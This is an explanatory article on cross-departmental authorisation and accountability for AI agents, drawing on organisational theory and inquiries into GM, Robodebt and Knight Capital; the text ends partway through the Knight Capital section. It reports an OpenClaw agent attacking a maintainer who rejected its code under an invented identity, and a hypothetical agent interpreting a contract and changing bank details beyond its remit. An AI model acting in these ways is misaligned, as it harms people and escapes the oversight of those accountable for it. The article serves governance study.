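# Cross-functional authorisation of AI agents whose actions span organisational silos

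## What it means to authorise an AI agent that works across departments

In cross-functional authorisation, several departments of an organisation decide whether an AI agent may act in systems that belong to more than one of them, and within what limits. It is needed because large organisations divide their work among departments. In a typical company, the procurement department chooses suppliers, the finance department pays them and the legal department keeps the contracts. Each has its own goals, software, data and approval rules. Management writers call such a department a silo if it also has little routine exchange with the others. The head of a silo can approve what happens inside it, so a task that runs through three silos needs approval from three people, none of whom has authority over the whole task.

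### Agents and fixed workflows

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out a task through software tools, in a loop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe this loop in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report funded by Australia's industry department. The model plans how to make progress on the task, acts with the available tools, observes the outcome and repeats. Ordinary software around the model, which they call the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. They use "plan" for output that would count as planning if a person had produced it, without implying anything about understanding or intent.

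A fixed workflow may also contain a language model. For example, a programmer can write a script that passes each incoming invoice to a model, extracts the amount and the date, and enters them in a form. The programmer has chosen the steps and their order, so anyone who reads the script can list the systems it will touch. With an agent, staff supply a goal and a set of tools, and the model selects the steps during the run. If one lookup fails, the agent may try another route, including one through a different department's system if it has access. Under Reid and colleagues' definition, a system without a loop is not an agent.

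A manager who approves an agent is approving everything that its tools and access make possible, rather than the known list of steps in a workflow. Company rules often don't cover this kind of approval. According to KPMG's article *As AI Agents Scale Across the Enterprise* (2026), traditional governance assumes either full human control or tightly scoped automation, and agents fall between the two.

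### Three decisions with one name

Whoever authorises an agent delegates some of their own authority to it. The person or body on whose authority the agent acts is its principal. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, stress that delegation assigns responsibility and authority as well as splitting a task into parts. It therefore raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. An agent that works across departments has several principals at once, each of whom has delegated different authority, often at a different time and for a different purpose.

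Everyday usage hides this, because people say "authorisation" for three separate decisions.

The organisation first decides whether to deploy the agent, and for what. An executive or the head of a business unit normally makes this decision, often after a committee with members from security, legal and IT has reviewed the agent's purpose, test results and expected cost.

The agent then needs permissions, which are technical rights to read, change or trigger something in a system. The department that owns the system normally decides who gets them, and an IT administrator creates the account and sets the rights. In practice, these responsibilities are often less clearly divided. The Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit industry body, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026 and found that responsibility for how agents log in and what they can reach was fragmented, according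 to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* A permission also tends to allow more than its purpose requires. For example, an agent with the right to edit supplier records so that it can correct a street name can also replace a bank account number.

Finally, a particular action may need approval. A supervisor or budget holder reviews and approves it, or managers set a rule in advance, such as that payments below a certain amount need no review. An agent's harness can pause the loop at a checkpoint until a person approves. It is unclear how often companies do this. ISACA (2026), a professional body for IT auditors and security specialists, polled more than 3,400 people in those fields, and 36% said that humans approve most AI-generated actions before execution. Another 20% did not know how humans oversee AI decisions in their organisation. The poll covered AI systems of every kind,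 so the share for agents could be higher or lower. Companies can also rule out whole classes of action. In KPMG's survey of September 2026, 49% had defined high-risk cases in which AI may not decide alone.

Approval in one of these decisions does not imply approval in the others. "Finance has approved the agent" can mean that the finance director backed the project, that an administrator opened an account for it in the payment system, or that a clerk clicked "approve" on one invoice. When they approved, the finance director saw the project's purpose but no individual cases, the administrator saw one system, and the clerk saw one invoice.

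### One invoice, three departments

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to handle supplier payments. Procurement lets it create and edit supplier records, which hold names, addresses and bank accounts. Finance lets it pay invoices that a finance clerk has approved. Legal lets it read contracts. The chief operating officer has agreed to the deployment.

An invoice for €18,400 arrives from the firm that services the company's forklifts. The bank account number on it differs from the one on file.

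| Step | What happens | Whose authority covers it | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads the invoice in the accounts inbox | Finance | |
| 2 | The agent opens the supplier's record and detects the different account number | Procurement | Finance to procurement |
| 3 | The agent opens the service contract, confirms the price and finds a clause that lets the supplier change its account by written notice | Legal | Procurement to legal |
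| 4 | The agent treats the invoice as written notice and replaces the account number in the record | Procurement | Legal to procurement |
| 5 | A finance clerk compares the invoice with the order and approves it | Finance | Procurement to finance |
| 6 | The agent pays €18,400 into the account now on record | Finance | |

The move from finance into procurement is a simple lookup that nobody would object to. The move into legal is more delicate. Legal agreed that the agent may read contracts, but the agent has now interpreted one, with no lawyer to check whether an invoice counts as written notice. Reid and colleagues name law among the fields where agents currently struggle most, because only a qualified practitioner can verify the output.

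Legal allowed the agent to read the contract but not to change anything. Back in procurement, the agent uses the contract as grounds for changing procurement's records. When it returns to finance, that change carries through to a payment. The clerk sees a familiar supplier, a correct price and a matching order, but the account number comes from the supplier record, which finance relies on procurement to keep right.

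If the forklift firm really has changed banks, the company has settled a bill in minutes that might have taken a week. But if a fraudster sent the invoice, the company has lost the money even though the agent stayed within its permissions at every step. This would be a combination harm, which arises from several actions that are each acceptable alone. Companies normally guard against such losses through separation of duties, the rule that no single person or agent may carry out every step of a sensitive transaction.

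This case involves all three kinds of decision. The chief operating officer authorised deployment for "supplier payments", and three departments granted permissions. A person authorised a particular action only once, when the clerk approved the invoice, and that approval concerned the debt. Nobody made a separate decision about the change of bank account, although the outcome depended on it.

### What a human employee brings to the same work

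People have long done work that crosses departments. An accounts clerk at the same manufacturer might have handled the same invoice with help from a colleague in procurement and perhaps a call to legal.

If procurement objects to what the clerk is doing, it can call the clerk's manager, who can settle the matter or take it further up. An agent with permissions from three departments has three sponsors and an administrator who keeps it running, but it may have no one in the manager's role.

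The clerk also has a job description, so colleagues know what the clerk's access is for. Someone who can open the contract archive to check payment terms will usually understand that this does not authorise them to interpret notice clauses. An agent's instructions can contain such limits, but its permissions often do not. In *The Agentic Governance Gap* (2026), an opinion article from INFORMS, the operations research society, Dave Chatterjee describes how organisations gradually widen an agent's permissions, often without reviewing their combined effect. A capability that staff added for one workflow becomes available in every task the agent handles.

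Personal liability also gives a clerk a reason to stop and ask when something looks odd. A clerk who sends money to the wrong account may be reprimanded or dismissed, and a dishonest one may be prosecuted. An agent has no job or liberty to lose, and the consequences of its actions fall on people, some of whom may never have seen the transaction.

The least obvious of these protections is slowness. The clerk cannot edit the supplier record and has to ask procurement, which may take a day. During that day someone can ring the forklift firm on its old number. The delay works as a safeguard whether or not any rule defines it as one. Chatterjee calls the human reviewer between recommendation and action a buffer, and points out that organisations adopt agents precisely to remove the delay. The article gives no data on how many errors the buffer used to catch. In the invoice example, though, the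 loss of protection is clear, because the agent completes the change before anyone in procurement can object.

This comparison can make people look better than they are. Tomašev and colleagues borrow two ideas from the study of human organisations that describe how staff fail to object. One is the "zone of indifference", the range of instructions people will carry out without much thought once they accept an authority. The other is the "authority gradient", a gap in rank or experience so steep that junior staff keep their doubts to themselves. Fraudsters who send false bank details rely on both. Tomašev and colleagues expect similar weaknesses in AI agents, which generally comply unless a request triggers a safety filter, and they warn that a small misunderstanding can spread far when one agent passes work to another. A hurried clerk and an agent might make the same mistake, but the clerk's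 has to get past more people.

Many organisations do not yet benefit from what ought to be a clear advantage of software, a complete record of what it did. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations cannot clearly tell agent activity from human activity. If the agent logs in through a clerk's account and changes the bank details, the log will show that the clerk changed them.

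### Rules that carry over unchanged

Much of what companies already require of staff applies unchanged to agents. Nobody can delegate authority they do not hold, so finance cannot allow the agent to edit procurement's records, even if that would make bills easier to pay. Staff should have only the access their task requires, under their own login, and should lose it when the task ends. Chatterjee likewise recommends limiting each agent to the minimum tools and data for its task.

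Actions that are hard to undo deserve a second check, whoever performs them. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending it, and flagging a database entry with deleting the database. Here, the company can still reverse the change of account number on the day it happens, but it may never recover the payment. That is a reason to check the account as well as the amount before paying.

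The limits on supervising people also apply to supervising agents. Organisational researchers use the term "span of control" for the number of workers one manager can effectively direct. Tomašev and colleagues want an equivalent for agents, meaning the number one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. That number will depend on the work, as it does with people. A supervisor who could check forty invoices a day from a clerk cannot check more just because an agent prepares four thousand.

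### How common such agents are, and how many have an owner

KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) gives the most direct figure on adoption. Between 28 April and 25 May 2026, KPMG, which sells advice on AI, surveyed 204 executives and business leaders at US organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. It found that 53% were deploying agents, and 48% reported that agents automate workflows spanning several functions.

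That second number is less reliable than it looks. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q1 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) put it at 73% one quarter earlier, although overall deployment hardly changed between the two surveys. The drop probably reflects who answered, or how they understood the question, more than a real decline. In McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) report that 40% of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents in one or more functions. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives the full sample as 1,719 people in 97 countries, 36% of whom work at organisations of that size. If only 40% are scaling agents in any function, KPMG's 48% must include many pilots. The surveys support no more exact conclusion than that a large minority of big companies let agents work across functions.

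All the rules above assume an accountable owner, a named person who answers for an agent's actions and has the power to stop it. Companies usually have a senior executive in charge of AI in general. Hinton (2026), in *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance*, reports on a survey of 514 chief information security officers by IANS, which sells security research and advice, and the recruitment firm Artico Search. Between 15% and 19% of respondents, depending on company size, said that no single executive is accountable for AI governance.

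Ownership of individual agents is much rarer. In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), only 15% of respondents said that more than three-quarters of their organisation's agents have a defined owner. The alliance surveyed 445 IT and security professionals in September and November 2025. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so it had an interest in alarming answers. Practice may also have changed since then. Still, the two surveys are consistent, because a company can have an executive in charge of AI governance but nobody responsible for its payments agent.

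## How responsibility gets lost between departments

An AI agent without an owner is a recent case of an old problem. Political scientists, sociologists and management researchers have long studied organisations that cause harm no member will or can answer for. They have mostly studied governments, space agencies and large firms, which divide work in much the same way as a company that approves an agent.

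### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the problem its usual name, "many hands". In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he observed that so many officials contribute to a government decision, in such different ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge or the whole organisation. Thompson rejected both responses and argued for judging individuals by whether their act or omission helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted knowingly and freely.

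Responsibility is hard to assign mostly because of the excuses people give, which Thompson (2017) examines in *Designing Responsibility*. Suppose the forklift invoice was fraudulent and the €18,400 is gone. The administrator who gave the agent its access may say that a colleague would have done so if they had not. Thompson answers that the colleague, and anyone else who might have stepped in, could use the same excuse, leaving nobody responsible. The finance clerk and the head of procurement may both say they did not know the account number had changed. Ignorance excuses people only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent, and managers can be responsible for a mistake they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. This kind of fraud is common, so the head of procurement, who let an agent edit bank account details, has a weak excuse. The clerk has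 a better one because they saw only the invoice and the order.

How one describes the outcome also affects how easy it is to find who was responsible. No single employee caused the loss of €18,400, but somebody had the authority to require a phone call to the supplier before any change of account, and that person is much easier to identify.

Individual responsibility therefore reaches further than people tend to think. In large disasters, though, Thompson finds that the harm far exceeds all the individual faults put together, so they don't fully account for it. He proposes giving named people the job of finding defects in the organisation's structure and fixing them, or at least recommending changes, and holding them responsible if they neglect it. Looking for the people who designed the old structure is less promising because it raises the problem of many hands again, since the people who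 knew of a defect may not have been the ones with the power to fix it.

Later philosophers reserve the term for cases in which one can reasonably hold the group responsible but none of its members, according to *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers, Sjoerd Zwart and others. The fraudulent invoice would not qualify if the head of procurement was negligent, but it would if everyone had taken reasonable care within their own department. The second case is harder for a company because disciplining someone would do nothing to prevent a repeat.

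Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a court or an auditor. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) start from this definition in their work on AI, *No One to Blame*.

A forum dealing with a large organisation often cannot tell who did what. Bovens describes four ways to respond. The forum can hold the organisation liable as a whole, go to the person at the top, hold every member liable for everything, or judge each person by their own contribution. Summoning the manufacturer's chief operating officer would be quick, but it would not show whose check had failed. Bovens considers judgement by contribution morally the most adequate, though it requires the facts that are hard to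 get. He also describes the reverse problem, "many eyes", in which one official answers to several forums with different standards. Whoever runs the payments agent is in that position. Finance wants bills paid on time and procurement wants accurate records, so one department may be pleased with a result the other considers a failure.

### Divided work and neglected coordination

Large organisations divide work among offices because they could not do it competently otherwise. The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic description of this arrangement, which he called bureaucracy. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) explains that his description is an ideal type, or model, of a hierarchical, professional and rule-bound body of officials.

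Weber's *Bureaucracy* describes offices with fixed duties, where rules strictly limit each office's authority. Officials have expert training, keep written files and follow general rules instead of granting favours case by case. Higher offices supervise lower ones, but at least in public office a superior may not simply take over a subordinate's work. Weber found much the same arrangement in private companies. The manufacturer's chief operating officer ranks above procurement, finance and legal but does not do their checks, and did not take them on by approving "supplier payments".

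Weber contrasts the modern office with older regimes, where rulers acted through personal trustees and court servants whose commissions were temporary and had no precise limits. An AI agent with a broad goal and access to three departments is more like those servants than a modern official. Yet the company still assumes that anyone who changes a supplier record works in procurement and has procurement's training and limits.

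Once an organisation has divided a task, someone has to put the parts back together. Heath and Staudenmayer (2000), in *Coordination neglect*, argue that organisations often fail at this because people's everyday theories about how to organise lead them to concentrate on splitting the task and finding a good specialist for each part, and to give too little thought to joining the results. The three permissions in the invoice example fit this description. Each department decided what the agent could do in its own system, and nobody planned for the agent carrying a conclusion from one system into another.

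Coordination neglect can occur even when people are diligent and act in good faith. *Coordination Problems in the Theory of the Firm* (2010), a post on an academic blog, argues that researchers have written far more about motivating people than about coordinating them, although highly motivated people often fail to coordinate. If that is right, a bonus for careful checking would not have saved the €18,400, because the missing check was nobody's job. Similarly, *Perspective neglect* (Williams, Lieberman and Amir, 2021), a later psychology paper, links avoidable waiting times and crowding to people's failure to consider what others are likely to do. That finding may not apply to supplier databases, however, because departments have rules and managers that crowds lack.

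### Structural secrecy

Information can fail to reach the person who needs it even when nobody is hiding it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, a term from her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets, had warned that cold could damage the rubber seals and advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle launched at 36°F (2°C).

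*The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 1996) concluded that managers had made a mistake, although the official inquiry left the impression that they had knowingly broken rules to keep to the schedule. It describes how knowledge was scattered among silos, and how a tendency towards secrecy within them made this worse. The Field Guide, a website that summarises safety research, lists the ingredients of structural secrecy as the division of labour, segmented information, and barriers between work groups and up the hierarchy. People at NASA had pieces of the evidence about the seals, but nobody put them together.

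The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 is closer to what happens between departments than Challenger, where the engineers spoke up and their managers heard them. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) recounts how a large piece of foam hit Columbia's left wing less than two minutes after launch. Engineers asked for high-resolution satellite pictures to assess the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but NASA's managers turned them down. Without adequate data, the managers had classed the strike as a "turnaround" issue, meaning maintenance on the heat tiles after landing, so the pictures no longer seemed urgent. The shuttle broke up on re-entry 16 days after launch.

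Vaughan found the same organisational causes in the Challenger and Columbia accidents, although the people had changed in between. This is a strong argument against blaming only bad managers. However, the official Columbia report is not an independent test of her theory, because she worked for the investigation board and wrote one of the report's chapters.

### Four gaps between departments

This research points to four ways a matter can end up with nobody responsible for it. They look alike after a loss, because everyone involved can point to somebody else, but each needs a different fix.

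In the simplest case, nobody is responsible for a decision. At the manufacturer, no one had the job of deciding whether an invoice can serve as written notice of a new bank account. Coordination neglect leads to this gap, because departments that define only their own parts don't define how those parts fit together. To close the gap, the company first has to notice the question and then decide who is responsible for answering it.

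Responsibility can also get lost when two departments must check the same change. For example, if company rules require both procurement and finance to confirm new bank details, procurement may approve changes quickly because finance looks again before paying, while finance trusts the supplier record because procurement maintains it. Neither department then actually checks the details. *The duality of shared responsibility*, an article on international law, warns that sharing responsibility can make it harder to determine who is responsible for what, and so create new gaps in responsibility. Thompson cites the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, which began with an explosion that killed 11 workers. Several agencies oversaw the drilling but none had overall authority, which he thinks probably contributed to the disaster. Similarly, General Motors' committees passed the problem of a faulty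 ignition switch among themselves for years. Adding a third check would be the wrong fix for the bank details problem, because it would give procurement and finance one more colleague to rely on.

Sometimes one person is clearly responsible for a decision but lacks the information to make it. The finance clerk has to approve the payment, but the change of account is recorded in procurement's system, where the clerk has no reason to look. This is a small-scale example of structural secrecy. More training for the clerk would not help, but a notice on the approval screen that the account number changed an hour ago probably would.

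Finally, the person handling a problem may know enough to act but lack the power to do so. Suppose a procurement analyst finds the forklift firm on a daily list of changed bank accounts. The analyst can correct the record, but only finance can hold a payment. Columbia's engineers were in this position when they wanted pictures that only their managers could request. Giving someone a new title does not give them the power they lack. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the official commission proposed a National Intelligence Director with personal responsibility for coordination, but Thompson notes that the director never received the authority over budgets and staff that the job needed. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites an analysis in which every accountability relationship covers some area of power that one party has handed to the other. By that account,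 the procurement analyst is not accountable for a payment they had no power to stop.

Real failures usually involve more than one gap, as the invoice example does.

### Approval units in six German agencies

In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) asked whether the way public bodies govern AI today would be adequate for agents. They reviewed the literature, and in February and March 2025 the first author interviewed six German officials from three federal, two state and one municipal agency for about half an hour each. The questions covered how their agencies approve and monitor digital projects, how departments share responsibility for a system that spans several of them, and what would have to change for agents.

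Firm rules existed mostly where the law required them. Only one official knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority over AI. The other officials' agencies handled AI through their existing offices for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility. These offices are often independent of the rest of the organisation, as EU law requires for data protection, and they can veto a project.

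They get involved when a project team consults them about starting a new project, processing a new kind of data, moving from a trial to an internal prototype or adding a feature. After approval, agencies do not generally treat oversight as a continuing task. The payments agent would easily go unnoticed under this process. When it first used a contract clause to justify changing a supplier record, it had no new data source or feature, so nothing would have prompted a consultation.

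Officials often described relations between project teams and approval offices as adversarial. A review could involve several slow rounds of redefining the project, so some teams cut back their projects before the reviewers saw them. If a team drops a doubtful feature because it expects a veto, the veto has served its purpose. But if the team drops a useful feature, or describes the project in a way that avoids questions, the office with the power to refuse ends up with less information.

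Officials who had worked less hierarchically reported more successful projects and smoother reviews. They mentioned steering teams and informal networks of AI specialists from different units. On the steering teams, experts from several functions, including the approval offices, help manage a project. One official said such structures were "unlocking the potential" of many projects.

Schmitz and colleagues conclude that agents will worsen problems that agencies already have. An agent produces too many events for operating departments to refer each one to a separate office, especially as communication between them already takes too much effort. The departments that use the agent must therefore do much of the oversight themselves, with some central coordination. But the officials said that staff outside the digital units have few digital skills and little time, and tend to see such extra duties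 as a burden. Schmitz and colleagues want oversight screens designed with the staff who will use them and written in their language, with separate tools for technical specialists. They also want people to be able to step in where old systems hide part of a process.

Six interviews can show that a pattern exists, but not how common it is. All six officials volunteered after taking an AI course that the first author coordinated. Most of the others on the course did not volunteer, often because of security or privacy concerns, so the most cautious agencies may be missing. People who choose an AI course may also have less patience with the offices that slow AI projects down. The evidence that the mixed teams succeeded comes only from people who took part in them, with no measure of errors or delays. The interviews mainly concerned ordinary digital projects, so the study's claims about agents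 are a forecast. The forecast is plausible because the approval process the study describes depends on someone noticing a change and reporting it.

### What silos protect

Governments tried to get departments to work together long before AI. In the late 1990s, Tony Blair's government in Britain adopted the slogan "joined-up government" for coordinating departments on problems, such as homelessness, that none could solve alone. According to a 2003 literature survey by the public-administration scholar Christopher Pollitt, the aims were to stop policies from undermining one another, make better use of scarce resources, bring together people who each understood part of a problem, and save citizens from having to go from office to office. Pollitt doubted that abolishing silos was the way to achieve these aims. Joint work takes up staff time, its results are hard to measure, and it can make it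 unclear who is responsible for them. Schmitz and colleagues report that later reforms with similar aims have had limited success, partly because administrative law and freedom-of-information rules push public bodies back towards formal procedure.

Silos also have benefits, most clearly expertise. A lawyer who reads contracts every day will know whether an invoice can count as written notice, but a procurement clerk probably will not. Some barriers protect confidentiality, since contracts may contain prices and settlement terms that most employees should not see. A company that gives everyone access so that they can coordinate risks leaking that information. Clear remits also help after a failure, because investigators can at least establish which department should have kept the supplier record correct.

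The strongest argument for dividing tasks is that it allows independent checks. Before the Gulf oil spill, one US agency both promoted offshore drilling and regulated its safety. Thompson argues that promotion would probably have overshadowed safety even without the corruption that investigators found there. The government later split the agency into three. Thompson thinks organisations should separate conflicting tasks, even though this involves more people, provided that the added people have a precise job and no interest that competes with it. Separation of duties inside a company rests on the same reasoning.

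Mixed teams can also weaken oversight. Thompson notes that overseers need inside knowledge and often get it through friendships with insiders, which can compromise their independence. A data protection officer who sits in the project team every week will understand the agent much better than one who sees a form twice a year, but may find it harder to say no. A company can have the officer attend the meetings and keep the veto outside the team, but the officer will still feel some pressure.

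### Old gaps and new ones

All four gaps appear in organisations staffed entirely by people, but an AI agent worsens some more than others.

The gap that AI agents probably widen most is the one where no department is responsible for a question. A clerk who needs another department's help has to ask for it, and the request brings the question to someone's attention even if no rule anticipated it. An agent already has access and chooses its steps as it runs, so it can settle a new question without any department learning that it arose. No one can assign an owner in advance to every question an agent might meet.

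Mutual reliance between departments changes less when an agent is introduced. Procurement and finance already relied on each other, but now both can also rely on the agent. Nguyen and colleagues' framework of conditions that prevent accountability includes automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output over one's own judgement. A clerk who thinks "the system has matched the account" has another reason not to check it.

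Whether an agent reduces structural secrecy depends on what it has to report and to whom. In the invoice example, only the agent had seen the invoice, the supplier record and the contract together, and it could have shown all three to the clerk. But if an agent sends every department a full log of thousands of actions, nobody will find the change of account in it.

A lack of authority matters more when an agent acts quickly. A procurement analyst with no authority over payments can still phone finance, which is usually enough if the payment is due next week. If the agent pays within minutes, even someone with the authority to stop the payment can do so only by acting at once or by having set a rule beforehand.

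When an agent acts, the party that took the action also cannot answer for it, a difficulty that human organisations do not have in this form. Nguyen and colleagues drew 20 warning signs of missing accountability from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and found 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source agent. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked the maintainer of a software project who had rejected its code. It acted under an invented human identity, and its operator could not be identified. OpenClaw is a single case, and the same researchers designed the test and applied it. A company also knows more about its own agents than outsiders knew about the one in the incident, though it loses part of that advantage if its agents log in through employees' accounts.

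## Three failures that crossed departments: General Motors, Robodebt and Knight Capital

Inquiries after a disaster give the most detailed accounts of how a problem that spans departments goes unresolved, because investigators can read the emails and question the staff. Three such inquiries examined why General Motors took 11 years to act on a deadly ignition switch, how the Australian government's Robodebt scheme billed people for debts they did not owe, and how the stockbroker Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes of faulty trading. None of these failures involved an AI agent, but Robodebt and Knight Capital both relied on software that acted in a great many cases before anyone stopped it.

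### General Motors' ignition switch

In 2014 General Motors (GM) recalled about 2.6 million small cars because the ignition key could slip out of the "run" position while someone was driving. When it did, the engine stalled, the power steering and power brakes cut out, and the airbags stopped working. GM attributed more than 50 crashes and at least 13 deaths to the switch, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). GM's compensation fund later paid claims for 124 deaths.

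GM asked Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 people. Valukas (2014) summarised the findings for the US Senate in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*. One engineer had approved a switch far below GM's own specification, and the people who later investigated the cars did not learn of this until 2013. Other engineers dealt with complaints about stalling, while safety investigators and lawyers dealt with crashes in which the airbags had not opened.

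The engineers knew about the stalling from the start of production, but they treated it as a matter of customer convenience. Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence* quotes Valukas's definition of a convenience problem, "something annoying but not particularly problematic", and notes that such problems got far less attention. The engineers who looked into the stalling in 2004 and 2005 did not know that the airbags would fail when the key slipped. GM had designed the car, so the information existed somewhere in the company, but an engineer dealing with an annoyance had little reason to ask an airbag specialist.

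A company can make the same mistake with a supplier's bank details. If procurement treats a new account number as a routine update, like a new phone number, finance will not learn of the change, even though it could lead finance to pay a fraudster.

GM even had a committee that should have made the connection. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes the Vehicle and Process Integration Review, which brought together engineers from different vehicle systems to recognise when a problem in one affected another. In late February 2005 GM told its dealers, but not its customers, that drivers could switch the engine off by accident and should take unnecessary items off their key chains. On 1 March the committee received a presentation with two possible "best solutions", neither of which improved the switch itself. Engineers then debated in various committees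 whether any fix was worth its cost. The right specialists were available, but their colleagues had presented the problem as an annoyance and asked them how much to spend on fixing it.

It is hard to say who rejected the fixes. *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), published by NAFUSA, an association of former US attorneys, quotes Valukas as writing that the switch passed through "an astonishing number of committees" and that the identity of any actual decision-maker was "impenetrable". Employees called agreeing to a plan in a meeting and then doing nothing the "GM nod". Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* reports that some employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any.

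In 2006 the engineer who had approved the weak switch authorised a stronger one but kept the old part number. Investigators therefore thought the switch was the same and could not explain why accident records changed so sharply around the 2008 model year. People outside GM connected the airbag failures to the switch as early as 2007. GM's staff did not make full use of information in their own databases that would have helped them do the same. By 2011 they knew of a pattern and suspected the switch, and GM's outside lawyers had warned of punitive damages. The investigation still dragged on, partly because the engineer told colleagues he had never changed the part. In 2013 an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer dismantled the switches and found the difference, but GM took another 10 months to recall the cars.

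Valukas concluded that both individuals and the organisation had failed. He listed individual errors, poor management, lack of training, inadequate policies and "byzantine committee structures". GM dismissed 15 people, including a vice president for regulatory affairs and a senior lawyer.

### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, which began with pilots in 2015 and ran until 2019. Two departments shared the work. The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for social security policy, and the Department of Human Services (DHS) dealt with recipients and collected debts. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reproduces the Commission's overview.

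Under Australian law, a person's benefit depends on what they earned in each fortnight. DHS instead took the earnings that employers had reported to the tax office and spread them evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost their job, and claimed benefits from January to June while correctly declaring no income. Averaged over 26 fortnights, their earnings come to A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would treat this as A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, and DHS would demand money back unless they could prove otherwise.

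DHS had compared tax data with benefit claims for years. In about 20,000 cases a year, an officer would check the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. Averaging was a rare last resort. In September 2016, DHS began sending 20,000 notices a week.

DSS had doubts about the law before the scheme began. According to LSJ's *crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, DHS officials set out the idea in June 2014 without mentioning any legal obstacle and described it to DSS in October. DSS consulted its own lawyers, who warned in November that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. The Royal Commission found no evidence that DSS passed this advice on to DHS at the time. But DHS knew of the problem by February 2015, when it told ministers in writing that DSS thought the scheme needed new legislation. On 20 February Scott Morrison,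 then minister for social services, agreed that the two departments should work on the necessary changes.

The doubts disappeared from the paperwork within two weeks, according to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an account by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission based on documents and testimony from about 40 witnesses. On 26 February Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, told a senior colleague at DHS that the way income was calculated could not change without legislation. The next day Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, told two DSS officials that the scheme would not use averaging, although the commission concluded that he knew it would. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was required. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March as one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio.

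DSS had agreed on the condition that DHS would calculate income in a particular way, but Wilson did not make sure that DHS met the condition. The DHS staff who designed the scheme did not properly involve their own legal division. By late January 2017 DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of everyone the online system had dealt with.

The departments had several later chances to stop. Members of an appeals tribunal set aside some of the debts because averaging alone could not prove them. DHS should have referred these rulings to DSS, which could have decided whether to appeal, but DHS corrected only the individual cases and carried on. In August 2018 outside solicitors sent DSS a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but nobody finalised it or acted on it. The government abandoned the practice in November 2019, after its most senior legal adviser reached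 the same view. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* records that mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the inquiry.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" and found that officials had colluded dishonestly to hide its lack of legal foundation. Several of its recommendations concern the boundary between the Department of Social Services (DSS) and the Department of Human Services (DHS). It said that legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation should go to Cabinet with the proposal, and that DSS and DHS's successor should have to share legal advice wherever their work overlaps. It also recommended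 that departments finish any draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, made millions of trades that nobody had ordered. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the stock market regulator, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), settled the case. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

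Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. SMARS contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more orders once it had traded the number of shares the customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program. After that, Power Peg would no longer stop when a customer's order was filled, but Knight did not retest it.

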